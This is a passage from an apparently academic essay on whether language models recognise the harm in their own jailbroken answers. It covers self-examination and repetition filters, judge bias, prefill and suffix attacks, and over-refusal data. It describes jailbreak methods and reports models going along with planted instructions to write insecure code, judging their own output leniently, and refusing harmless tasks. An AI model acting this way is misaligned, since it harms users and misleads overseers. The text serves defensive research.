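If the answers were the same with and without the filter, the drop in attack success equals the share of harmful answers the judge caught. Across all five attack types, the drop is about 92% for Qwen and about 71% for Mistral. Both models apparently caught every harmful answer produced by the suffixes and the nested fiction, but only about 70% of those produced by attacks that used examples of compliance.

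These percentages are rough. In the last row, Mistral's attack success rises from 24% to 28%, even though a filter that only withholds answers can't make more attacks succeed. Either the two figures come from separate runs or the grading was inconsistent, so differences of a few points in this table mean very little. The larger gaps still suggest that a judge's true-positive rate depends heavily on the type of attack, even when the judge never sees the attack itself.

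Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test of false positives, using 150 borderline requests that complied with OpenAI's safety policy but that a model might refuse. Self-examination wrongly blocked 2% of them with Qwen and none with Mistral. Answers to borderline requests presumably contain some alarming vocabulary, so these results make the topic-matching explanation somewhat less likely, at least for these two models.

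Self-examination did much worse against a multi-turn attack in which another model keeps revising its requests based on the answers. The attack still succeeded 74% of the time in the first round and 96% within three rounds. Zhao and colleagues don't give its success rate without a defense, so it's impossible to calculate how much the judge caught. Harmful content spread over several answers may well be difficult to recognize from any one of them.

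### Outputs, requests and other judges

Zhao and colleagues' judge probably evaluated the model's output, although they describe the method inconsistently. In their introduction, they describe self-examination as a way of deciding whether the user's input is harmful, but in describing their experiments, they write that the model judges the generated content. The second description is more likely to be accurate because it comes with implementation details. It also agrees with *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, which classifies the method as a check that a model performs on its own responses.

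The distinction matters because a model can be much better at judging a request than at resisting it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests hidden in nested fiction. The model identified all of them as harmful when asked to classify them, but resisted only 34% when it received them as ordinary requests. This gap is relevant to whether the model could have recognized the harm from the prompt. It doesn't measure how often the model would flag the resulting answers, so it doesn't replicate the 98% figure.

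Some tests that do look at answers use a different model as the judge. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, found that "self-defence" was the best of five defenses for a group of small open models. It left Llama 3.2 1B vulnerable to about 9.5% of 74 attack prompts, and Qwen3 4B to none. However, DeepSeek-R1 judged every model's answers, and it saw the user's request too. They picked it because it reasons well and had held up against attacks. The result is good evidence that a capable model can screen the answers of weaker ones, but not that Llama 3.2 1B can recognize its own harmful answers.

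Small models can be poor judges of their own answers. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) asked several open models whether answers to harmful requests were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 judged nearly all answers from their own families to be refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classified as compliance. ChatGPT-5 is a reasonable reference because its verdicts correlated at about 0.98 with human labels, although the humans labeled answers to only ten prompts. Some models made the opposite mistake and missed refusals from a version whose weights the researchers had edited to suppress refusing.

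Recognizing whether an answer refused a request seems easier than judging whether the answer is harmful, so if a model mistakes compliance for refusal, there is little reason to trust its judgments of harm without testing them. The two tasks are different, though, and a model could fail at the first and still do well at the second.

### Larger and newer models

There doesn't seem to be a good published test of self-examination on a frontier model. In such a test, people or a validated grader would label a large sample of the model's jailbroken answers, a fresh instance of the model would judge the same answers, and the researchers would report both the true-positive and false-positive rates. The available studies each do part of this.

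*ADVERSA* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often models flag their own jailbroken outputs. It attacked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 over several turns and had each model score every response, including its own, on a scale where 3 means partial compliance. The judges gave a 5 only in conversations where the jailbreak succeeded, and whenever one judge gave a 5, the other two did as well. So the model that wrote the worst responses agreed with the others about them. But there were only 15 conversations, which is too few to tell whether models score their own responses differently, and *ADVERSA* describes the question as open. Most responses scored 1 or 2, so there must have been even fewer serious failures to judge.

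There is more evidence on code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one experiment, they gave the model software projects with planted comments that told it to write insecure code, and kept the cases where it did so. The model then rated the security risk of its own code from 0 to 10, either in a new conversation or in the one where it had written the code. Models generally gave more lenient ratings in the original conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed the planted instructions.

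The models rated the risk higher in a fresh conversation than in the original one. In a simulated office where an AI agent leaked confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the original. The fresh conversation corresponds to standard self-examination, so this result partly supports premise 1.

Risk ratings don't give a true-positive rate until someone decides which score counts as a flag. Khullar and colleagues also kept only the code that had followed the planted instructions, so their risk experiment has no harmless code with which to measure false positives. When they asked models whether their own code was correct, they had both good and bad examples, because they could run tests on the code. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 (0.5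 is chance). The score fell to 0.92 when the question came in the next turn and to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response. So recent models can be very good at judging whether their own code works when asked in a new conversation, but they may be worse at deciding what is harmful.

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models judge text from their own family more leniently, even in a fresh conversation. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. The judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. *DistressBench* (2026), which measures how models support people in a crisis, found no material favoritism when Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick judged responses from 25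 models.

Llama 4 Maverick's scores show why the adjustment is necessary. Maverick appeared to favor its own family by a wide margin, but it gave generous scores to all models. Once *DistressBench* adjusted for that generosity, Maverick was very slightly harsh on its own family. The gap between Llama 2's accuracy on its own answers and on GPT-3.5's calls for the same caution, because a difference between two sets of texts can look like a difference in how the judge treats the models that wrote them.

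### The first premise

This evidence gives premise 1 qualified support. In a fresh conversation, with a question that suits the model, some models flag nearly all of their own blatantly harmful answers and few ordinary harmless ones. It's reasonable to expect a capable current model to do at least as well on similar texts, although nobody seems to have published the test. Support is weaker for answers whose harm depends on the request, for answers that arrive in pieces, and for some types of attack, where two small models missed around 30%. It's weakest for the harmless answers that jailbreak attempts also produce, which matter most to the argument, because the false-positive rates come mainly from other kinds of text.

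An operator who uses the judge as a filter can tolerate some false alarms or send flagged answers to a second judge. The filter makes users safer whether it detects the harm itself or only matches vocabulary, as long as it still works when the vocabulary changes. The judge also doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer. In the first version of Phute and colleagues' study, Claude flagged 19 of the 20 harmful texts that Vicuna had written.

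## How the form of the question changes the verdict

Llama 2 raised far more false alarms when the question came before the text instead of after it. In *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) told models to repeat their own outputs, without asking about harm at all, and treated a refusal as a sign of harm. The same model sometimes called a text harmless when asked and then refused to repeat it.

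### Asking for a copy

PARDEN works in four steps:

1. The model answers a user as usual, possibly under a jailbreak.
2. A fresh instance receives the finished answer as the last item in a list. The earlier items are harmless, such as the opening of a haiku, and the instruction is to "safely repeat" them all in order. The software starts the reply by copying the harmless items, so the model only has to continue.
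3. The software compares the model's copy with the original answer.
4. If the two are too different, it treats the answer as harmful and withholds it.

The comparison uses BLEU, a word-overlap score from research on machine translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the copy's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the original, *w*ₙ is the weight given to sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty for copies that are too short. A perfect copy scores 1. The average score was about 0.95 for harmless texts and 0.44 for harmful ones, so a threshold between the two separates most harmless texts from most harmful ones.

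An average of 0.44 is surprisingly high if the model usually refused. In one printed example, a refusal scored 0.49 although it shares only a few words with the original. That score would make more sense if the software had compared letters instead of words, but this is a guess. The method works either way, as long as refusals score lower than copies.

The model needs to copy only the start of the text. The first five tokens of the copy separated harmful from harmless texts with a score of 0.944 (0.5 is chance), and using 60 tokens raised the score only to 0.960. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals usually show in the first few words.

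### Copying compared with classifying

Zhang and colleagues compared repetition with the direct question that Phute and colleagues had used. For the open models, they made the direct question an adjustable test by subtracting the model's score for "No" as the next word from its score for "Yes". They then set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful texts and compared the false positives.

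The harmful texts came from two sets of prompts. One is mostly requests for help with something harmful, such as writing malware, and the other is mostly insults and threats. The table shows the false-positive rates for models judging their own outputs.

| Model | Harmful texts | Classifying | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Answers to harmful requests | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Insults and threats | 1.8% | 0.4% |
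| Mistral 7B | Answers to harmful requests | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Insults and threats | 85.0% | 100% |

When Llama 2 is asked to classify its own answer to a harmful request, a flag multiplies the odds that the answer is harmful by about 3.6. When it is asked to repeat the answer instead, a flag multiplies those odds by about 45. Both methods work well on insults and threats, so the form of the question matters much less there.

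Claude 2.1's scores for individual words weren't available, so the researchers used its written verdicts. With classification, Claude flagged 69.2% of its own insults and threats and 2.7% of harmless texts. With repetition, it flagged 90.0% and 1.1%. Repetition did better on both measures, so Claude wasn't simply flagging more of everything.

But repetition had no advantage when Claude judged Llama 2's answers to harmful requests. When the threshold was set so that repetition caught the same 76.7% of harmful answers as classifying, it produced slightly more false positives (1.3%, compared with 1.1%). Classifying seems to be less accurate than repetition for some models on some texts, but not in every case.

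Mistral's results are about as bad as random guessing, which would flag 90% of the harmless texts in order to catch 90% of the harmful ones. Mistral beat that only slightly, and only when it classified insults and threats. The researchers expected repetition to fail here because they regard Mistral 7B as not safety-aligned, and a model that seldom refuses requests would also seldom refuse to repeat a harmful text.

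The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the harmful texts came from prefills, because optimized suffixes worked on only 60 of 520 requests. The harmless texts were answers to ordinary instructions, such as an explanation of software tests in Python, and a model has little reason to refuse to copy those. The researchers also noticed that models copy gibberish badly, so a low score doesn't always mean a refusal. The word "safely" in the instruction hints at what the tester is looking for, and running the test without it would show how much the hint affects the result.

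### Labelled harmless, then refused

In two of the printed examples, the model answered "not harmful" when asked directly, then refused to copy the same text. The first is a fake news story about a cyberattack on financial institutions. The second is a script with a function whose name describes downloading and installing malware.

The model's refusals may reflect a judgment that the outputs were harmful, or only a reaction to alarming words. It declined to repeat the news story because a cyberattack of that size could have severe consequences for the people and institutions affected. That reason would apply equally to an accurate report of a real attack, whereas this story is harmful because someone made it up to cause panic. For the script, the model said that it couldn't provide code to install malware, but it could have learned what the code was for from the function's name.

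Claude 2.1 refused to repeat a list of violent threats, calling such statements harmful and unethical. But when asked to classify the same list, it replied that it didn't have enough context to judge, though it added that such statements should be taken seriously. So part of Claude's apparent weakness at classifying may be reluctance to give a verdict.

### What the refusal measures

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a later check can work. First, a model can't foresee its whole answer while writing it, but a judge sees the finished text. That may explain why checking helps, but it can't explain why repeating beats classifying, because the model sees the finished text in both. They attribute that difference to what they call domain shift. Safety training gives the model examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, but few or no examples of harmful texts followed by the label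 "harmful". Unlike a request to classify harmful text, a request to repeat it resembles the training examples.

Tests on a wider range of models give this some support. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) gave 13 models 1,442 harmful requests in several formats. The models answered the requests, chose the better of a harmful answer and a refusal, and labelled answers safe or unsafe. Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to only 0.3% of the plain requests, but it chose the wrong option 56.2% of the time and mislabelled 26.7% of the answers. Guessing would get about half wrong on either of the last two tasks. Claude 3 Haiku failed less often, at 0%, 4.3% and 7.7% on the three tasks.

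If the trouble is an unfamiliar format, a few examples of the format should help. When Mou and colleagues added three worked examples to the labelling task, 10 of the 13 models made fewer errors. Llama 3 8B's error rate fell from 43.0% to 15.6%, but Llama 2 7B got worse. The examples may also have taught the models what the testers counted as unsafe, so the improvement may not be due to format alone.

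The rival explanation is that safety training teaches models to refuse text with certain surface features, and that asking a model to repeat text triggers this habit more readily than asking it to classify the text. Mistral's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model without safety training would fail under either one.

There is good evidence that surface features affect whether models refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on general instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety examples responded to harmful requests. When the responses contained a stock refusal followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless questions in one test set that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. When the responses contained only the reason, it answered 71%, and it still complied with no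 more than 6% of harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that models may refuse harmless questions because harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, which models learn to refuse too.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied small models and varied the harmfulness of requests separately from their use of alarming words. Refusal depended mainly on harm, so the models weren't only matching vocabulary. But alarming words also led to some refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that PARDEN's false-positive rate could be higher than 2.0% for harmless texts about dangerous subjects.

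Neither explanation accounts for how much refusal depends on the task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to do harmless things with texts that were sometimes sensitive or harmful. These are some of its refusal rates:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 36.7% |
| Say whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neutral | 27.7% |
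| List its keywords | 24.0% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 1.6% |
| Put its words in random order | 0.5% |

The model refused to translate the texts more often than it refused to shuffle their words, which suggests that it wasn't reacting only to the words. An aim of avoiding usable harmful text could explain that gap, but not why the model refused to label sentiment far more often than it refused to label parts of speech. A sentiment label is a single word that can't help anyone do harm, while labelling parts of speech reproduces the whole text in order. There were 49 translations and 186 shuffles, so differences between the texts may account for part of the gap between translation and shuffling, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

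A model's refusal to copy a text reflects its judgment of both the text and the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for models asked to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. The input is toxic but the task is acceptable, so a refusal is a mistake even if the model is right about the toxicity. Harmfulness and refusal may also be separate signals inside a model. PARDEN's low false-positive rate shows that refusal is useful for telling harmful text from ordinary text, but not that it reflects the model's judgment of harm more directly than a yes-or-no answer does.

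### Harmless text with a harmful purpose

PARDEN fails on some answers that are harmful only because of what the user wants them for. In the paper's example, a user asks for a review that manipulates customer ratings for financial gain. The model writes five-star praise for the product and customer service, and repeats it almost word for word when asked to.

It's hard to say what the judge got wrong. A satisfied customer could have written exactly the same review. This one is harmful because nobody bought the product, and that fact isn't in the text. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the case should count as a miss, since the user could have claimed to want a genuine review and received the same words.

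"Harmful output" can mean several things. A threat can hurt the person who reads it, instructions for making a poison do harm if someone follows them, and a fake review does harm when someone posts it as genuine. A judge that sees only the text can recognize the threat and probably the instructions, but can't distinguish the fake review from a real one.

A response can also be objectionable because of who gives it. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a Haiku judge rated most responses in one category unsafe on the grounds that language models shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges disagreed. Some of that disagreement seems to be about what a model's role should be, so reading the text more carefully wouldn't resolve it.

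Developers also have to choose among these meanings. Yuan and colleagues evaluated training that focuses on outputs, but they still sorted requests by intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. Dual-use requests may look benign but can serve malicious ends, so the same answer can be appropriate for most users and dangerous for a few.

The tester could also show the judge the request, but only about 4 of the 520 harmful cases were of this kind, and a second check adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a share *b* of harmless cases, and the two err independently, together they wrongly flag 2*b* − *b*² of them, which is nearly 4% when *b* = 2%.

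The fake review reverses the usual problem for the argument about knowing compliance. The model that wrote it was given a request that openly stated a dishonest purpose, while the later judge was given only a cheerful review. If the judge calls the review harmless, that is no evidence that the complying model failed to register the harm, because the judge lacked the information that made the review harmful. Premise 3, which says that the judge evaluates what was at issue when the model complied, fails in this case.

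### One verdict or several

Even small changes in wording can change a verdict. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the same question, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use them to judge six models' answers, including its own, to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, Claude called between 4.8% and 21.9% of its own answers harmful, and between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's. Most of the variation came from rewording the question, not from bigger changes such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately.

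The breakdown by type of harm is more reassuring. The share of answers rated harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 versions for copyright requests, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other type. For cybercrime, the average was 15.0% and the range was 3.5 points. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could move the overall rate by about 10 points on its own. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which version was most accurate, and the answers were to plain requests, not jailbreaks.

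A forced choice can also produce an apparent endorsement that the model wouldn't otherwise give. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models and found that some refused a harmful request but picked a harmful option when the same request came as a multiple-choice question with no way to decline. Adding an option to refuse brought the failures close to zero for several of the more capable models.

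Models can look better at recognizing jailbreak prompts as harmful than at resisting them. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B recognized 84% of a sample of 500 jailbreak prompts as harmful but resisted only 8%. Mou and colleagues' finding that models refuse plain requests better than they classify them therefore doesn't hold in general.

Sometimes the judge gives no verdict. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 of 800 pairs of requests and responses. A person who graded them instead found that 14 of the responses were refusals, 17 were unclear, and only 3 complied with the request. Counting Claude's refusals to grade as verdicts of "harmful" would have been wrong in most of these cases. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that after researchers removed some of the weights from models,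 some of the models refused almost anything that involved harmful content, even a request to say whether it was harmful. The researchers had to start the model's answer with a neutral phrase to get a verdict.

A model's verdict on a text seems to depend on how the question is asked. In Elga and Rayo's terms, each question format is another row in the access table. For blatant texts, the verdicts often agree across formats, as they did for Llama 2's insults and threats, so it's reasonable to speak of a stable verdict. For a fake review or a paraphrase of a protected text, "the model calls this harmful" is incomplete until the tester says what the model saw, what it was asked to do and which answers it could give.

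Asking a model to repeat its answer provides evidence that a yes-or-no question can't. A model that refuses is refusing to write words it wrote earlier, so the difference between writing and judging can't fully explain the change. The word "safely" may explain some of it, and the rest could come from the absence of the jailbreak or from having the finished text in view.

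## What changes between answering and judging

When a tester pastes a jailbroken answer into a new conversation and asks whether it is harmful, three things usually change at once. The jailbreak text is gone, the prompt contains the finished answer, and the task is to classify a text instead of helping a user. Any of these changes could explain why the model classifies the answer as harmful.

A tester can separate the effects of the changes between answering and judging by making fewer of them at once. For example, asking the model whether the request is harmful, while keeping the jailbreak in place and showing no answer, changes only the task.

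### Judging the request, the answer or both

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues ran an approximate test of whether models judge their own jailbroken outputs as harmful. They added optimized suffixes to 100 harmful requests and gave them to three small open models. Vicuna answered 95 of the requests without refusing, Mistral answered 89 and Llama 2 answered 45. A judge then classified either the request with its suffix, the answer alone, or both as safe or unsafe.

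When the judge was given only the attacked request, attack success against Vicuna fell from 95% to 0%. The judge was often a different model from the one that had answered, but Vicuna was also tested as a judge. With the same weights, it flagged all 100 requests as unsafe, including the 95 it had gone along with. The judge's input included the attack suffix but not the answer, so flagging a request required neither removing the suffix nor showing the judge the answer.

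The table shows the attack success rate when each model judged its own inputs or outputs.

| What the judge saw | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 95% | 45% |
| Attacked request | 0% | 0% |
| Answer | 0% | 1% |
| Attacked request and answer | 3% | 2% |

Assuming the answers were the same in both conditions, Vicuna flagged all 95 of its own answers as harmful when given the answers alone, and 92 when also given the attacked request. Llama 2 flagged 44 of its 45 answers when given them alone and 43 when also given the request. These differences are small enough to be chance.

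An answer counted as harmful if it contained no refusal words, so some of Vicuna's 95 "harmful" answers may have been useless or off topic. This doesn't affect the 0% attack success rate for requests, because Vicuna blocked every request. But the 0% for answers is harder to interpret. A discerning judge would have passed any harmless answers, raising the recorded rate above zero, so either all 95 were harmful or Vicuna flagged some that weren't.

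The prompts that Brown and colleagues print for Vicuna cast the judge as a security officer monitoring itself, a role that gives it a strong hint that something may be wrong. The model therefore had more reason to be suspicious when judging than when answering. The researchers also found that some attacks can mislead both the judge and the model that answers, though these worked less well than attacks on an undefended model.

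### Harmless requests with a suffix

A control in the same study showed a more serious problem. Brown and colleagues gave the judges 100 harmless requests, on subjects such as drawing a portrait or brewing coffee. They tested each request alone, with a meaningless placeholder string attached, and with a suffix optimized to attack Vicuna. The table shows how often each judge called the harmless requests unsafe.

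| Judge | No suffix | Placeholder | Optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

The three open models flagged every request that had an optimized suffix attached, whether it was about hacking a database or drawing a portrait. Their verdicts on these requests therefore can't be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

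*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses a score that makes this easy to see:

detection score = ½ × (share of harmful requests flagged + share of harmless requests passed)

A judge that flags everything scores 50%. On requests without a suffix, Vicuna scores 99% and the other three models score 100%. On requests with an optimized suffix, all three open models score 50%. GPT-4 scores about 66% on these, although it flagged about 99% of the harmful ones. If the underlying request were equally likely to be harmful or harmless, a flag from GPT-4 would raise the probability that it is harmful to only about 59%.

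It's debatable whether these flags are mistakes. Brown and colleagues say it's unclear what a judge should do, since the same suffix can draw out harmful answers when it follows a different request. A judge could reasonably be suspicious of a portrait request that ends in gibberish. But it would then be detecting signs of an attack, and the argument that models knowingly comply depends on their recognizing harm. Vicuna may not even be detecting attacks, since it also reacts to the placeholder, which doesn't attack anything.

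The request-only result still rules out the possibility that the suffix works by making harmful requests look harmless. If it did, we would expect the judges to call those requests safe, and they almost never did. However, the result doesn't show that the judges recognized the harm despite the gibberish. The same doubt applies when the judge sees the request and the answer together. The answer-only condition mostly avoids this doubt because the answer doesn't normally include the suffix, but all three changes again happen at once in that condition.

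Jailbreaks that use fiction are a useful comparison because they don't involve gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B was much better at classifying harmful requests hidden in nested stories than at resisting them. The equivalent control would put a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, inside the same stories. If the model flags that request too, it may be reacting to the elaborate framing.

### How an opening commits a model

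A suffix usually works by making the model open its answer with agreement, which the model then continues. A judge's reply opens with a verdict, which the suffix wasn't designed to influence, so a suffix that works on a model that is answering might fail on one that is judging.

Qi and colleagues show how safety training can leave this gap. Let *h* be a harmful answer to a request *x*, and *h*₁ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

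π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₍>₁₎ | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can make a model very unlikely to write a harmful answer by lowering only the probability of the answer's first token. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and the probability of the rest of the answer given the first token is 0.9. The model would then write this answer less than once in a thousand tries, and it would look very safe. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model completes the answer 90% of the time.

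To see whether real models are like this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared what a safety-trained model and its base version predicted at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the safety-trained model's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's predictions were fairly close to the base model's.

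Results from prefills of different lengths are consistent with this. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. So most of the effect came from the first five tokens, long before the answer was complete.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer are followed abruptly by a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. After this training, five-token prefills succeeded 2.8% of the time and 40-token prefills 4.5%. The success rate of optimized suffixes also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

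The 256 examples probably taught the model to apply its existing knowledge of what is harmful at a point where it hadn't been applying it, since so few examples seem unlikely to have taught it that knowledge. This is some evidence that the knowledge was available while the model was complying. But the harmful request remains in the context, in plain words, throughout these examples, so the model may have learned to refuse such requests at any point in an answer without assessing the answer so far.

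In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, even the standard safety training method suppressed unsafe tokens to some extent well into the answer. But the weakness persisted in newer models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer prefills, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

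### Letting the model start again

If commitment to an opening matters this much, a model might refuse as soon as it can start a new reply, even if the harmful text is still there. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They gave it harmful requests and inserted the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, written by another model that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They then did one of three things:

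- When they let Gemma continue the answer, it refused 0.4% of the time.
- When they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, as if Gemma were starting a new reply, it refused 90.8% of the time.
- When they asked Gemma whether its previous response was harmful, it flagged the response 99.2% of the time.

The request and the harmful text stayed in the model's context in all three cases. In the second case, nobody asked about harm, yet opening a new turn closed about 92% of the gap between continuing and judging. On three other sets of requests, it closed 83% to 95%.

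This is strong evidence that a model can object without being asked about harm. It also suggests that harmful text in the context isn't enough to make a model object, because Gemma continued after 500 tokens of it.

The new turn probably doesn't make the model refuse everything. The researchers ran the same checks during Gemma's ordinary answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words. Gemma refused for 6.2% of the questions when a new turn started, and flagged harm for 20.6% when asked about it. However, these answers didn't begin with a prefill, so they aren't an exact match for the harmful ones.

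It is less clear what Gemma was refusing. The request was plainly harmful, and Gemma refuses nearly all such requests when it answers from the beginning. A new turn puts Gemma back in the position where it was trained to refuse, so it may have been refusing the request and ignoring the 500 tokens that followed. Researchers could test this by pairing an innocent-looking request with a harmful answer and then opening a new turn.

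Other evidence suggests that the markers themselves help trigger refusals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that removing the markers that follow a harmful request cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% and Llama 2 7B's from 100% to 85.3%. The requests were worded the same, so a change in their harmfulness can't explain these drops.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that chat models "inherently know when their continuation is harmful", partly because a probe could detect harm from the activations at the inserted marker. The refusals alone support the weaker conclusion that a model well into a harmful answer would often decline to start it again.

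### The same pattern in factual mistakes

Models also defend false answers with claims that they reject when asked separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call this "hallucination snowballing" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 of each kind: whether a number is prime, whether a state ever had a senator who attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

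Both models gave "yes" or "no" as the first token more than 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, it denied that 9677 is divisible by 13.

On average, GPT-3.5 recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The 2024 version of the study adds Llama 2 70B, which recognized 94%. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-3.5 recognized 96.6% of the flights it had made up but only 36.9% of its false factorizations, so on prime numbers it usually repeated the mistake. GPT-4's lowest rate was 74.3%, on senators. The study reports GPT-3.5's rate on senators as 68.6%, but the count beside it, 98 out of 153, is 64.1%. If the count is correct, GPT-3.5's average is closer to 66%.

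The flight questions make the cleanest comparison because the list of flights was in the prompt both times. A model that invented a flight from K to G could identify it as nonexistent when given the same list in a new session, without relying on recall. The second question was narrower, though, because it concerned a single flight instead of a whole route.

The recognition rates come without a false-positive rate, because the researchers checked only claims that supported wrong answers.

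Better evidence for commitment comes from having the models reason before they answer. When Zhang, Press and colleagues told them to reason step by step first, GPT-3.5's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. If the false claims had come only from missing knowledge, delaying the answer shouldn't have helped nearly so much. But extra reasoning also gives a model more computation to find the right answer, so avoiding an early commitment doesn't explain all of the improvement. The 2024 version reports mixed results for Llama 2 70B. On harder questions that combine several problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were still wrong more than half the time.

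The parallel with jailbreaks is partial. In the factual case, a model gets the first word wrong because it can't work out in one step whether a large number is prime. A plainly harmful request poses no such difficulty, and safety-trained models usually refuse it from the first word. In a jailbreak, the attack causes the bad opening. In both cases, a model that has begun in a certain way goes on to write things it would reject if asked about them separately, and it may not register the problem while it writes.

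### A crossed experiment

These results come from different models, attacks and questions. A single experiment could test all eight combinations of the three changes: whether the model is shown the jailbreak, whether it is shown the answer, and whether it is asked to help or to judge. When the model is already shown an answer, helping could mean repeating it, translating it or adding the next step.

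The table gives predictions for an attack that works on a plainly harmful request. Each of the last four columns assumes that only one explanation applies. Under "context", the judge labels the output harmful because the jailbreak is no longer present. Under "finished text", it does so because its input includes the answer, and under "question", because someone asked about harm.

| Jailbreak in view | Answer in view | Task | Knowing compliance | Context | Finished text | Question |
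|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Help | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | No | Judge | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Yes | No | Help | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| No | Yes | Judge | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Yes | No | Judge | Flags | Misses | Misses | Flags |
| Yes | Yes | Judge | Flags | Misses | Flags | Flags |
| No | Yes | Help | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
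| Yes | Yes | Help | Complies | Complies | Refuses | Complies |

The first four rows, including standard self-examination (the fourth), can't distinguish between the explanations, but they are still needed as a baseline. Brown and colleagues tested all four with Vicuna, which answered only 4 of the 100 harmful requests when they had no suffix and flagged all 100 when asked to judge them.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a more careful design for the first two rows. A model predicts whether it will refuse a request and rates the request's harm from 1 to 5, then receives the same request in a fresh context and answers it. The 300 requests range from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and a third are borderline, so a model's ratings can be compared with its behavior on requests where the two might not match even without a jailbreak.

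The fifth and sixth rows show whether the judge still objects when it can see the jailbreak. Brown and colleagues' judges objected in both cases, which seems to count against the context explanation. The fifth row also seems to count against the finished-text explanation. But this evidence is weak because the judges also flagged harmless requests with suffixes. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own insecure code more leniently in the original conversation, which suggests that context has some effect.

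Knowing compliance and the question explanation predict different results only in the seventh row. PARDEN tested this case, and Llama 2 often refused to repeat its harmful answers. The question explanation doesn't predict these refusals, unless the word "safely" in the instruction was enough to raise the idea of harm.

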